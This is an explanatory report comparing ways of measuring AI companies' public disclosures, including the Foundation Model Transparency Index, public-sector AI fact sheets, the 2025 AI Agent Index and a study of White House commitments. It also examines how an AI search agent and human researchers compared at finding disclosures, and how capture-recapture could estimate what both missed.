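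IBM has a commercial reason to make this effort. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* presents the score of 95 as one of the credentials in the company's sales pitch. It also says that transparency guided Granite's development from the start. If so, the index partly recorded a policy that IBM already had. In 2024, some companies told the FMTI team they were taking part because customers had asked about transparency.

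There is weaker evidence that a score alone makes a company more open. Bommasani and colleagues tested this by comparing previously scored companies with new ones, an idea they took from an audit of face recognition systems. A year after researchers showed that three companies' systems were less accurate for some demographic groups, those companies had narrowed the differences considerably, while two companies new to the audit still had large ones. In the 2024 FMTI, by contrast, the eight previously scored developers averaged only about one point more than the six new ones.

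Both groups had written reports that year, so the comparison does not show whether the reports had an effect. It does suggest that asking a company specific questions brings out more information than publishing a low score for it a few months earlier. But the groups also differed in other ways, and 14 developers are too few for a firm conclusion.

Disclosures that companies make because of the index add to public information, but they don't show how open a company is when no one is scoring it. Readers can assess both with the 2024 edition because it separates new disclosures from old ones. About 44 of the average 58 points came from information that was already public. The 2025 paper gives no such breakdown, which makes its scores harder to interpret.

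### Fact sheets for public-sector AI

Governments that buy AI systems also rely on what sellers write about themselves. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied the fact sheet used by the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public-sector organisations. The fact sheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and governance. Vendors generally have to complete it to join the coalition, which keeps a public registry of completed fact sheets.

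Two of the researchers scored 39 completed fact sheets independently and then resolved their disagreements. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, in which 1 means minimal information, 2 partial and 3 substantive. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. The researchers partnered with the coalition's leadership and attended its meetings, but their conclusions are critical.

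Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, for which 16 of the 39 fact sheets earned the top mark. Twenty-two earned the lowest mark for their description of training data. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". More than half of the fact sheets contained no performance results, and most of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. None of the reported results came from a publicly available dataset, so outsiders could not easily compare them.

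The interviews help explain this. Many vendors saw the fact sheet as a chance to attract customers, and some answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time spent writing reports. Vendors also worried that competitors would read their answers, since the registry is public and anyone can request government documents. Many build their products on another company's model and don't know what data it was trained on.

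Agencies wanted to use the fact sheets to judge quality and risk, but the coalition mainly checks that they are complete, not that they are accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not certify products based on fact sheets alone. They see the fact sheets as a useful way to start a conversation between buyer and seller, which trials or independent audits should follow.

They also suggest that similar problems may affect other schemes that ask AI companies open-ended technical questions. They did not test this, and the FMTI differs from the fact sheet in important ways. Its indicators specify what an answer must contain, and its scorers can withhold the point, so an answer like "proprietary methods" would earn nothing. Large developers also know far more about their models than a small vendor that builds on them, so they can less often claim not to know about the training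 data.

The vendors' incentives seem to apply to AI developers too. Developers in the 2025 FMTI likewise disclosed much more about permitted uses than about training data, and gave similar reasons for withholding information. Precise questions and example answers can stop a company from passing off a vague statement as a disclosure, but they can't make it answer. Amazon, for example, declined to answer on 33 indicators.

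## Searches of public documents by human researchers

If a company doesn't report on itself, researchers have to find its disclosures themselves. The FMTI team wrote a search protocol for this in 2023 and used it again in 2025 for the six companies that sent no report. Other researchers have run similar searches on AI agents and on AI companies' promises to the White House. These searches can confirm that a company published something, but they can't completely rule out that it published something the researchers missed.

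### The 2023 protocol

Stanford CRFM published the protocol with the first index. The team accepted only material that developers themselves had made public by 15 September 2023, and followed these steps for each company:

1. Compile a list of the company's main documents about its model. OpenAI's list had 16 entries, including the GPT-4 technical report, the pricing page and the usage policies. Meta's had three.
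2. Search these documents and the company's website for keywords linked to each indicator. For energy use, the team searched OpenAI's site through Google for "gpt-4 energy" and "gpt-4 efficien", a stem that covers both "efficient" and "efficiency".
3. Read the first ten results of each search. The researchers used a private browser window to limit the effect of personalised results.
4. Stop once a piece of evidence fully justifies the score. Record the source and the reasoning, with a link to an archived copy of the page.
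5. If nothing turns up about how the company distributes its model, try the product itself or its documentation. Where only business customers had access, the researchers used public test pages instead.
6. If there is still no evidence, give a score of 0.

When the two scorers disagreed, it was usually because one had overlooked relevant information or because they interpreted the indicator differently.

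Scoring an indicator 0 takes much more work than scoring it 1, because researchers stop searching once they find a sufficient document. With two keywords per indicator, as in the energy example, they would have to run 200 searches and check up to 2,000 results for a company that had published nothing.

The searches also covered some companies better than others. For Amazon, the team searched only the web pages about its Titan model. Those searches could not return Amazon's general acceptable use policy, which the team had added to the starting list by hand. Amazon scored 12 points, the lowest that year, and the narrow search may have lowered its score by a few points.

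When the team reused this method in 2025, some of Alibaba's and DeepSeek's documents were not available in English, so a Chinese-speaking team member annotated the indicators that depended on them. Wan and colleagues do not describe a separate search in Chinese, so it is unclear how well the team could find documents that exist only in that language.

### Thirty AI agents

AI agents are systems that use tools such as web browsers to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. The team used language models to list 95 candidates, then selected general-purpose products that were open to the public and either popular or made by a major company.

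Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total, using documentation, websites, research papers and product demonstrations. They did not test the agents. Each researcher covered the same fields for all 30 agents, so that one person judged, for example, every agent's emergency stop controls.

At least one other researcher reviewed every entry, and the team had to resolve discrepancies in 37 of them, or under 3 percent. This figure isn't comparable with the FMTI's agreement rate, because the reviewers checked existing entries rather than scoring from scratch. The team also used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to search the web for possible errors, and people checked each of its suggestions.

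Developers had four weeks to correct the entries about their products. Only 23 percent replied, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. For the other 26, developers gave the team little or no help in finding documents it had missed.

The team found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The index has eight safety fields for each agent, or 240 in total, and 135 of these were blank. Safety fields therefore make up 18 percent of the index but 59 percent of the blanks.

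| Safety field | Agents with no information found (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Third-party testing | 22 |
| Known incidents | 22 |
| Internal safety evaluations | 21 |
| Types of risk evaluated | 19 |
| Sandboxing (confining the agent to a restricted environment) | 17 |
| Capability benchmarks | 15 |
| Guardrails | 9 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 8 |

These figures total 133, two fewer than Staufer and colleagues report, but the difference is too small to matter. Agents for businesses had the highest share of blank safety fields, at 66 percent, compared with 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat products. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only one with information in all eight fields.

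A blank in the field for known incidents may mean that there were none, rather than that the developer failed to disclose them. Without that field, a little over half of the safety fields are still blank, so the main finding holds.

Some fields are also blank because the team counted only information about the agent, not about the model it runs on. Most of the 30 agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish safety tests. A blank for safety evaluations can therefore mean that there are published tests of the model but none of the agent. Staufer and colleagues argue that tests of the model are not enough, since an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning. That is a good reason for the rule, but readers could easily think a blank means nobody has tested any part of the product.

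The researchers also drew cautious conclusions from missing information about Chinese products. They found a published safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, and found recognised compliance standards for only one. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website, notes that these companies may comply without documenting it publicly. Two native Chinese speakers reviewed this part of the search. The team did not search in other languages, although the index includes companies from Germany and Norway.

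### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what all 16 had published by the end of 2024 about keeping these commitments.

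The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an exact quotation. For instance, they split the commitment on protecting model weights into three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

The team first collected each company's main documents. It then used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done on each indicator since the start of 2023. The researchers read the pages that Perplexity linked to, but used them only to supplement their own search.

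Companies satisfied an average of 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent.

Companies could receive some points without disclosing anything. Half of the 16 companies make no audio or image models, so they automatically received all four points for watermarking, which are worth 13 percentage points of the total.

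The scores are also less reliable than the FMTI's. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent. Because companies earned about half of the points, chance would produce roughly 50 percent agreement, which puts Cohen's kappa near 0.51. Researchers conventionally call that moderate agreement, though Wang and colleagues describe the 75.6 percent as substantial. The disagreement is partly due to the wording of the commitments, since phrases like "protecting children" leave a lot of room for interpretation.

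The companies' scores were lowest on protecting model weights, one of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues state that 11 of the 16 companies scored 0 and that the average was 17 percent. But their detailed scores give Palantir all three points, which leaves 10 companies at 0 and raises the average to 23 percent. The overall average of 53.3 percent is correct only if Palantir's points are included, so 10 is probably the right number.

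A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may also keep its security measures secret to avoid helping attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the security commitment makes little sense for signatories that hardly develop models.

### Why the 2025 index looks better on model weights

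Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights in the White House study, while eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 FMTI earned its point for protecting them. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to new disclosures that companies made for the index.

New disclosures explain only a small part of the difference between the two studies. From the published FMTI scores, one can infer that the eight companies that earned the point were AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Only six companies appear in both studies, and most of those had already published something by the end of 2024.

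| Company | White House study: points for protecting weights (of 3) | 2025 FMTI: point for preventing theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2 | Yes |
| Amazon | 1 | Yes |
| Google | 1 | Yes |
| IBM | 0 | Yes |
| Meta | 0 | No |

Among these six companies, the number with at least one point rose from four to five, and only IBM changed. Most of the zeros in the White House study belong to companies that the 2025 FMTI did not score, such as Adobe, Apple, Nvidia and Salesforce. The other three companies that earned the FMTI point (AI21 Labs, Mistral and Writer) never signed the commitments, so they have no earlier score for comparison.

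The methods differ too. IBM could add new information in its FMTI report, while Wang and colleagues could use only what was already public. The FMTI also has one broad indicator on weight protection, and the White House study has three specific ones. The two results are therefore compatible, and together are weak evidence that the industry has become more open about protecting weights.

### "Not found" and "not published"

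A company can score 0 because it published nothing, because the searchers missed what it published, or because they found a relevant document and judged it insufficient. Adobe, for example, disclosed that its staff try to provoke harmful output from Firefly, its image generator, but Wang and colleagues gave it a 0 for internal testing because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. They also gave Adobe a 0 for protecting model weights, noting that they had found no relevant evidence.

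Staufer and colleagues use labels to separate some of these cases. "None found" means they found no public information, "None" means they confirmed that the feature is absent, and "Not applicable" means the field does not apply to the agent. Confirmation usually has to come from the company. The 2023 FMTI protocol likewise allowed researchers to stop searching early and give a 0 if they found evidence that justified it, though this was rare.

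Summaries of the results often blur the difference between information that a search did not find and information that was never made public. Wang and colleagues define a 0 to mean that their search "did not surface" sufficient documentation. Wan and colleagues, describing the same study, say the 11 companies "made no information public", a stronger claim than the search can support. Staufer and colleagues similarly describe the 135 blank safety fields as having no public information available.

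How far a reader can trust a "not found" depends on two quantities: the search's recall, *r*, and the share of companies that really have published the information, *b*. If the searchers make no false positives, then:

share of "not found" results that are truly unpublished = (1 − *b*) / [(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *r*)]

Suppose the searchers find 80 percent of what is public. If half of all companies have published a given item, 83 percent of the "not found" results are correct. That share rises to 98 percent if only a tenth have published it and falls to 36 percent if nine-tenths have. A score of 0 is therefore more reliable for something companies rarely disclose, such as the sources of licensed data, than for something nearly all of them publish, such as a usage policy.

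A second searcher helps less when both people start from the same list and use the same keywords, because they are likely to miss the same documents. If two people each found 80 percent of the documents independently, they would together miss only 4 percent.

### Why people mostly miss things

Wan and colleagues report that the errors in the FMTI team's own searches were mainly false negatives. False positives are easier to catch because a researcher who awards a point has to name a source and explain why it satisfies the indicator, so a colleague can check that source and disagree. When a researcher misses a document, the colleague has no source to check. Documents are also easy to miss because, according to Wang and colleagues, companies often withdraw them from their websites or bury important ones several layers deep.

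The companies' responses in 2023 give a rough idea of the number of errors. Eight of the ten companies contested an average of 8.75 scores each, and could cite only information that had been public by the cut-off date. Their total scores rose by an average of 1.25 points. The team probably missed more than this, because companies had only two weeks to respond and may not have known all of their own documents. In 2025, the search agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators for each of the six companies.

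Companies have no reason to object to points the team awarded by mistake, so their responses can't show how many there were. Most of the evidence that such mistakes are rare comes from the researchers themselves.

### The cost in time

Wan and colleagues estimated that the human search for the six companies in 2025 took weeks of work. For the White House study, the researchers reviewed hundreds of documents to make 480 decisions.

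The work involved limits how many companies or products a team can cover. Staufer and colleagues note that one online directory lists more than 600 agents, but they chose to document 30 in depth. It also means results are out of date by the time they appear. The White House study came out in August 2025 but describes what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a company that released a security policy in January 2025 would still have a 0. Staufer and colleagues suggest that language models with search tools could cover more agents, but they preferred human annotation for its quality.

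## AI search agents and human researchers compared on the same companies

In 2025, while the FMTI team's researchers searched by hand for disclosures by the six companies that had sent no report, the team also ran an AI search agent on the same companies and all 100 indicators. The team wanted to test whether an agent could take over part of the search and to catch anything the researchers had overlooked. Wan and colleagues published the results in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

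On average, the agent found more information than the researchers on 13 indicators per company and less on 8. The agent's lead came entirely from the downstream indicators. The experiment did not measure how much public information both searches missed.

### How the agent worked

The agent combined Claude 4, Anthropic's flagship model at the time, with a program that gave it one indicator at a time. Each indicator went through four steps:

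1. The program filled in a standard prompt with the company, its model, and the indicator's name, definition, notes and example disclosure.
2. Claude searched the web with up to ten queries, and could refine each query after seeing earlier results. The search covered only domains that the team had listed for that company, such as its website and its pages on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code.
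3. If Claude found a link to a PDF, such as a system card or technical report, the prompt instructed it to extract the full text with a second tool and not rely on the snippet in the search results.
4. Claude returned a structured answer, and the program checked its format.

The prompt asked for five things in each answer:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Score | 1 if the evidence clearly satisfies all of the indicator's criteria, otherwise 0 |
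| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Evidence found | Key findings, each with a link |
| Missing information | Criteria that the evidence does not satisfy |
| Justification | A detailed explanation of the score |

The team limited the agent to company domains because news reports don't count as disclosures, but this also kept it from finding useful context. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* cites a page on the website of CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, as a sign that Alibaba has licensed data from China Media Group. A researcher probably found that page, since it is not on an Alibaba site. The page earned no point, but readers can learn from it that Alibaba may have a deal that is missing from its own documents.

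With ten queries for each indicator, the agent could run up to 1,000 searches per company, about five times as many as the researchers' protocol would require with two keywords per indicator. The agent was also prompted to search thoroughly before making any judgment, while the researchers could stop at the first sufficient document.

### How the team used the agent's findings

The team kept the evidence, justification and notes on missing information from the agent's answers but discarded its scores. Experts then checked the findings and added the relevant ones to the reports on the six companies. Two team members scored each report in the usual way. According to Wan and colleagues, no AI system proposed or directly determined any published score. The agent could still affect a score indirectly, because the scorers saw evidence it had found.

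A likely example is the web crawling indicator in Stanford CRFM's report on Anthropic. To earn this point, a company must disclose its crawler's name and how website owners can opt out. The evidence begins with a passage from the Claude 4 system card that describes the crawler but doesn't name it. The report then lists a help-centre article and a contact address containing the name ClaudeBot, with links in the format that the agent's prompt prescribes. It also cites the system card again, at a different web address.

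The format and repetition suggest that this second part came from the agent, though the report does not identify who found what. If so, the agent helped earn the point, because the scorer cited the name ClaudeBot in awarding it. The agent found more than the researchers on only one upstream indicator for Anthropic, which may be this one.

Wan and colleagues do not report how many points the agent's findings added, but many of the findings cannot have added any. Alibaba earned seven points in the six largest downstream subdomains, and the remaining subdomain, accountability, has only three indicators, so its downstream total was at most 10. The agent found additional information on 14 of Alibaba's downstream indicators, so at least four of those additions earned no point. The number is probably higher, because the researchers must have found some of the evidence for Alibaba's points themselves.

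### Results for the six companies

Members of the FMTI team compared the two searches for every company and indicator. They marked each pair of results as the same or similar, or recorded which side had found more relevant information. In the table, a side is "behind" on an indicator if the other side found more.

| Company | Agent behind | Upstream | Model | Downstream | Researchers behind | Upstream | Model | Downstream |
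|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 16 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Midjourney | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| xAI | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | **48** | **17** | **15** | **16** | **78** | **3** | **23** | **52** |
| **Mean** | **8.0** | **2.8** | **2.5** | **2.7** | **13.0** | **0.5** | **3.8** | **8.7** |

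The agent did better than the researchers for five companies and equally well for Alibaba. The researchers would have had less information on 78 of the 600 combinations of company and indicator if they had relied only on their own search, and on 48 if they had relied only on the agent. Merging the two searches gave them the better result in all 126 cases.

Wan and colleagues publish only counts and averages. Dividing the counts by the number of combinations in each domain gives these rates:

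| Domain | Combinations of company and indicator | Agent behind | Researchers behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 × 6 = 204 | 17 (8%) | 3 (1%) |
| Model | 30 × 6 = 180 | 15 (8%) | 23 (13%) |
| Downstream | 36 × 6 = 216 | 16 (7%) | 52 (24%) |
| All | 600 | 48 (8%) | 78 (13%) |

The agent was behind on about the same share of indicators in every domain. The share on which the researchers were behind varied much more, from 1 percent upstream to 24 percent downstream. Across the upstream and model indicators, the agent was behind on 32 and the researchers on 26, so an index with fewer downstream indicators could have favoured the researchers.

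The differences between domains are also fairly consistent across companies. The researchers did better upstream for five companies and tied with the agent for Mistral, where the two found the same amount on every indicator. The agent did better downstream for five companies and tied with the researchers for Midjourney.

The two searches gave the same or similar results on the other 474 combinations, or 79 percent. This figure measures agreement, not accuracy. It includes indicators where both searches found the same document and indicators where neither found anything. The second group may be large because the six companies disclosed so little.

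### Why the results differ by domain

Wan and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how companies publish upstream and downstream information. Most upstream information is in a few long documents that a searcher has to read and understand in depth. Downstream information is often easy to understand but scattered across many pages, such as help articles, policies and product documentation.

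The Alibaba report cites a single document, the technical report on Qwen 3, for 12 of the first 16 upstream indicators. For the indicator on synthetic data, meaning training data that AI models generate, it combines three passages on different stages of training. The scorer counted four sources of synthetic data across these passages, which earned the point. A search for "synthetic data" might lead to one of the passages, but someone who has read the whole document is more likely to connect all three.

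The agent's design probably made this kind of reading harder. Its prompt covered one indicator at a time, so the agent apparently had to find and read the same technical report again for each of the 34 upstream indicators, whereas a researcher can read the report once and use that knowledge for all of them. The design helped on the downstream indicators, because each one got up to ten queries of its own.

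The companies had also published less upstream information. In the three largest upstream subdomains, the six companies earned 15 of 156 possible points (10 percent), compared with 64 of 198 (32 percent) in the six largest downstream subdomains. The agent was behind on a similar share of indicators in both domains, so it did worse upstream relative to how much information was available. The researchers were behind about 16 times as often downstream as upstream, which the difference in available information only partly explains.

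The agent's upstream results may also reflect trouble reaching some documents. The link to the Qwen 3 report leads to a preprint server, which is not among the examples Wan and colleagues give of the agent's permitted domains, although they do list such papers among the researchers' sources. The agent might still have reached the report through a link on one of Alibaba's pages, or found another copy. But Alibaba accounts for 8 of the 17 upstream indicators on which the agent was behind, so a problem with one document could have greatly affected the total.

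Language may also explain some of the differences between what the agent and the researchers found. The team's Chinese speaker did an extra round of information gathering for Alibaba and DeepSeek, because English searches on Google might miss some of their disclosures. The agent still found more than the researchers on 14 of Alibaba's 36 downstream indicators, the most for any company. But it found more on only five of DeepSeek's, so language can't be the whole explanation.

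### What the comparison leaves uncertain

The judges belonged to the team whose search they were comparing with the agent's, and they knew which results were the agent's. They may have favoured their own team's work, which would make the agent's lead more convincing.

Other features of the comparison may have favoured the agent. Its answers were much longer than the researchers' notes, and a judge might mistake a longer answer for a more informative one. The agent may also have found more in some cases because the researchers stopped once they had enough evidence to justify a point. For example, if both find a usage policy that justifies the point and the agent also finds two related blog posts, the agent has found more, but the researcher hasn't missed anything the score required.

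Wan and colleagues do not report whether a second person repeated any of these judgments, so the comparison has no agreement rate. Deciding which of two answers contains more relevant information is harder than checking whether one exists. If the judges were wrong in only 5 percent of the 600 cases, they made 30 errors, which equals the gap between 48 and 78. Random errors would be unlikely to produce the large differences between upstream and downstream results, but they could easily change the figures for a single company.

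Wan and colleagues also don't give the number of false positives, reporting only that the agent produced both false positives and false negatives. Some of the material it retrieved looked relevant but was not. For example, a page on the general efficiency of a company's data centres might seem to answer the question about the energy used to train a model.

Identifying such errors often required expert knowledge. The Anthropic report shows the kind of judgment involved, although it doesn't record who found the material. Anthropic's earlier research papers had described the instructions it gave to data workers, but the scorers gave the company a 0 for disclosing them because it was unclear whether it still used those instructions for the data behind Claude 4. Someone who checked only whether the papers covered the right topic would probably have accepted them as evidence.

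Without a count of false positives, it is hard to tell how much work the agent saved. If experts had to reject 20 irrelevant findings to get 78 useful additions, the checking was well worth the effort, but if they had to reject 500, it might have taken as long as another search by hand. Wan and colleagues see potential for large savings because the human search took weeks, but they don't report the agent's running costs or how long experts spent checking. They conclude that agents are better suited to assisting human researchers than to replacing them.

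The agent, which used Claude, also assessed Claude's developer, Anthropic. It was behind the human researchers on 9 indicators for Anthropic and ahead on 13, close to the averages of 8 and 13. But these counts might not reveal a bias in Anthropic's favour. Claude could have treated weak evidence about Anthropic as sufficient. That would appear in its scores or false positives, and the team did not publish either for individual companies. Any such bias is unlikely to have affected the index directly, because people checked the agent's findings and set the scores. A future test could avoid the problem by running agents based on two developers' models on every company.

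The experiment used one agent, and Wan and colleagues do not describe repeated runs. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a second run might have found some different documents. Newer agents make different kinds of errors. The results are therefore a better guide to which disclosures are hard for humans and for agents than to how today's agents would perform.

### Estimating what both searches missed

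The comparison measures each search only against the other, so the judges had no way to know if both had missed a document the companies had published. Scientists in other fields estimate such omissions with a method called capture-recapture, or mark-and-recapture.

Biologists developed mark-and-recapture to count animals. They catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second group. If 60 percent of the second group have marks, the first round probably caught about 60 percent of the population. In *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, Loe and Jensen (2015) apply the same reasoning to scientific publications on a topic, which are also too numerous to count. They propose using the estimate to decide when to stop a literature search, as some medical researchers already do.

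For two searchers, the calculation requires three numbers: how many items the first searcher found (*n*₁), how many the second found (*n*₂), and how many both found (*m*). A common version is the Chapman estimate, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about a computer-checked mathematics project, gives as:

estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

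In the experiment, there were on average 8 indicators per company on which only the researchers found relevant information, and 13 on which only the agent did. If both found information on another 25 indicators (a hypothetical number), the researchers' total would be 33 and the agent's 38.

The estimated total is 34 × 39 / 26 − 1 = 50. The two searches together covered 25 + 8 + 13 = 46 indicators, so both probably missed information on about four. The researchers' recall would be 33 out of 50, or 66 percent, and the agent's 38 out of 50, or 76 percent. Their combined recall would be 92 percent.

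In this example, adding the agent's search would also make a "not found" result more reliable. The researchers alone would find no evidence for 67 indicators, and the company would have published nothing on 50 of those (75 percent). The researchers and the agent together would find no evidence for 54 indicators, including the same 50 (93 percent).

The calculation is not possible for the real experiment because Wan and colleagues do not publish the number of indicators on which both searches found information. They report only how often the results were the same or similar, on average 79 indicators per company, and this includes cases where neither search found anything. The estimate depends heavily on the missing number:

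| Both found information (invented) | At least one found information | Estimated number that both missed | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 9.5 | 77% |
| 25 | 46 | 4.0 | 92% |
| 50 | 71 | 2.0 | 97% |

The items that both searches missed are probably mostly downstream, even though the agent found so much downstream information. The Chapman formula estimates the number of missed items by multiplying the number that only the first search found by the number that only the second found, then dividing by one more than the number that both found. For the six companies combined, the published counts give a product of 17 × 3 = 51 upstream and 16 × 52 = 832 downstream. The downstream estimate would therefore be higher unless the two searches had more than 16 times as many items in common downstream as upstream.

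### When the estimate goes wrong

Capture-recapture assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that an item found by one searcher is no more or less likely to be found by the other. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), which works out the method for two people compiling a literature survey, warns that the method fails if some items are much harder to find than the rest. Both searchers then find mostly the same easy items, and the large overlap makes their search look more complete than it is.

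This is a concern for AI companies' websites, where important documents can be several layers deep. Suppose the company in the example had also published information on 20 more indicators where neither search could reach it. The estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 70, and the combined recall would be 66 percent instead of 92 percent.

A researcher and an agent are probably more independent of each other than two researchers who follow the same protocol. Their results differed on 126 of 600 combinations, and in different domains. But both searched many of the same company websites, and either would struggle to find a page that no search engine has indexed.

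False positives distort the estimate in the opposite direction. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* shows that if one list is complete and correct, the simplest version of the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 divided by the other list's precision. With a precision of 80 percent, the estimated total would be 25 percent too high. In the example above, eight irrelevant findings left in the agent's list would raise the estimated total from 50 to about 60. Experts would therefore have to remove the agent's false positives before the calculation.

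The judges' categories also make capture-recapture hard to apply. The method needs a record of whether each searcher found each item, but the judges recorded which side had found "more". If the researchers found two relevant documents for an indicator and the agent found three, counting this as something that only the agent found would make the overlap too small and the estimated omissions too large. It would be better to count individual documents or passages and to record separately what each search returned.

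Additional searchers would make the estimate more informative. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes a version for a group of reviewers who search independently. It uses the number of documents found by exactly one reviewer, by exactly two, and so on, to estimate how many documents every reviewer missed. Extra human searches are expensive, but a team could add several agents for much less. The agents would need different models and search tools, because repeated runs of the same agent are likely to miss the same documents.

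### Testing against known answers

A more direct test would use companies whose disclosures are already known. Software engineers have tested capture-recapture in this way. In experiments by Briand and colleagues, described in the paper on the mathematics project, professionals inspected four documents specifying what software should do. The researchers had put 15 to 29 known defects back into each document, so they could compare any estimate with the true number.

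The 2024 FMTI reports offer something similar, though less complete, because they separate new disclosures from those that were already public. A team could give an agent archived copies of the companies' websites from before the index appeared and count how many of the older disclosures it found. That would measure the agent's recall without relying on what researchers happened to find.

The agent might also find genuine disclosures that are missing from a company's list, because companies sometimes overlook their own documents. Experts would have to check any finding that isn't on the list before counting it as a false positive.

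## Agents and humans compared on other search tasks

The FMTI experiment tested only one agent, built on a 2025 model. Newer studies have compared agents with people at finding researchers' online profiles, answers in large document collections, and facts on the open web. None of these tasks involves AI companies' disclosures, but each resembles part of the work of collecting them.

### Finding researchers' profiles

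Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, 2026) built an agent for a medical research centre in Chicago. The centre has to document what its former award holders achieved. In July 2026 the agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, searched research databases and the open web for evidence about ten researchers. As in a transparency search, the evidence was scattered over many sites, and each finding needed a source a reviewer could open.

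The team compared the agent with people on one type of evidence, profile pages such as a university homepage or a LinkedIn page. People searched for five of the researchers without AI tools and for the other five with an AI chat assistant, whose suggestions they verified. People then checked each profile against its source, whether the agent or a human searcher had found it.

| Human search | Profiles found by either side | Human recall | Agent recall |
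|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI (5 researchers) | 33 | 82% | 82% |
| With an AI assistant (5 researchers) | 46 | 85% | 76% |

Most of the gap in the second row arose because the agent could not query Google Scholar. All four recall figures are somewhat too high, as is usual with pooled results.

These figures are detailed enough for a capture-recapture estimate, unlike the FMTI's published counts. In the comparison without AI, each side found 27 of the 33 profiles, including six that the other missed, so they had 21 in common. The Chapman formula gives a total of 28 × 28 / 22 − 1, or about 35, so there were probably one or two profiles that neither side found, and each side had a recall of about 78 percent. However, five researchers are a very small sample, and a profile page is easier to recognise than a partial description of training data.

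Arvan and colleagues also measured false positives. Two staff members independently reviewed 507 of the agent's findings, and both considered 414 of them (82 percent) usable, sometimes after an edit. At least one reviewer rejected each of the other 93, for these main reasons:

- 33 cited a weak source, such as a directory of doctors.
- 22 described an ordinary activity, or overstated the evidence, where the centre wanted a completed impact.
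- 16 credited the researcher with work in which they had only a minor role.
- 8 belonged in another category, and 8 gave no source.
- 4 had a broken or mismatched link, and 2 were irrelevant.

Most of these errors involved real information that did not meet the centre's criteria, as in the FMTI experiment. Invented sources were rare, and the four bad links may include pages that had gone offline.

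Each reviewer spent a median of 14 minutes per researcher, or under 20 seconds per finding, while staff estimated that compiling a record by hand would take 15 hours. Checking a passage against the detailed notes of an FMTI indicator would take longer than 20 seconds. The reviewers could also add anything the agent had missed. They added nothing, even though the agent had missed at least 17 profiles of the same ten people in the other comparison. Reviewing an agent's findings is therefore a poor way to detect its false negatives.

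### Answering questions from document collections

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested skills closer to those needed for reading technical reports. Professional annotators wrote 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents, 131 of them financial. On a test set of 500 questions, people and agents used the same keyword search tool. The best agent, based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answered 82.2 percent correctly, the same as the people.

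However, they succeeded on different questions. The people alone were right on 54, and Gemini alone on 53. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy. At least one was right on roughly 93 percent of the questions. This supports pairing an agent with a person, and suggests that a second agent would add less, because models tend to fail on the same questions.

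People also searched more efficiently. They had the right answer after one query on about half of the questions, while Gemini did on only 12 percent and needed about nine steps to catch up. When a search failed, people quickly changed their approach, while agents often made small changes to the query and kept working on questions they never solved.

The researchers measured this with the Kuiper statistic. They sorted the questions by the number of steps taken and tracked how far the running count of correct answers strayed from what average accuracy would predict. A high value usually means a searcher spent many steps on questions it then got wrong. People scored 14.6, Gemini 25.8 and GPT-5 Mini 73.2. By this evidence, the FMTI agent's limit of ten queries per indicator was reasonable, and a much lower limit would have made it miss many findings.

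The results partly match the FMTI agent's weakness on long documents. When a question required several pages of the same document, people answered 80 percent correctly and the two best agents answered 67 percent correctly. When it required several documents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82 percent, Gemini 73 and people 72. There were few questions of either kind, so Claude's lead may be due to chance.

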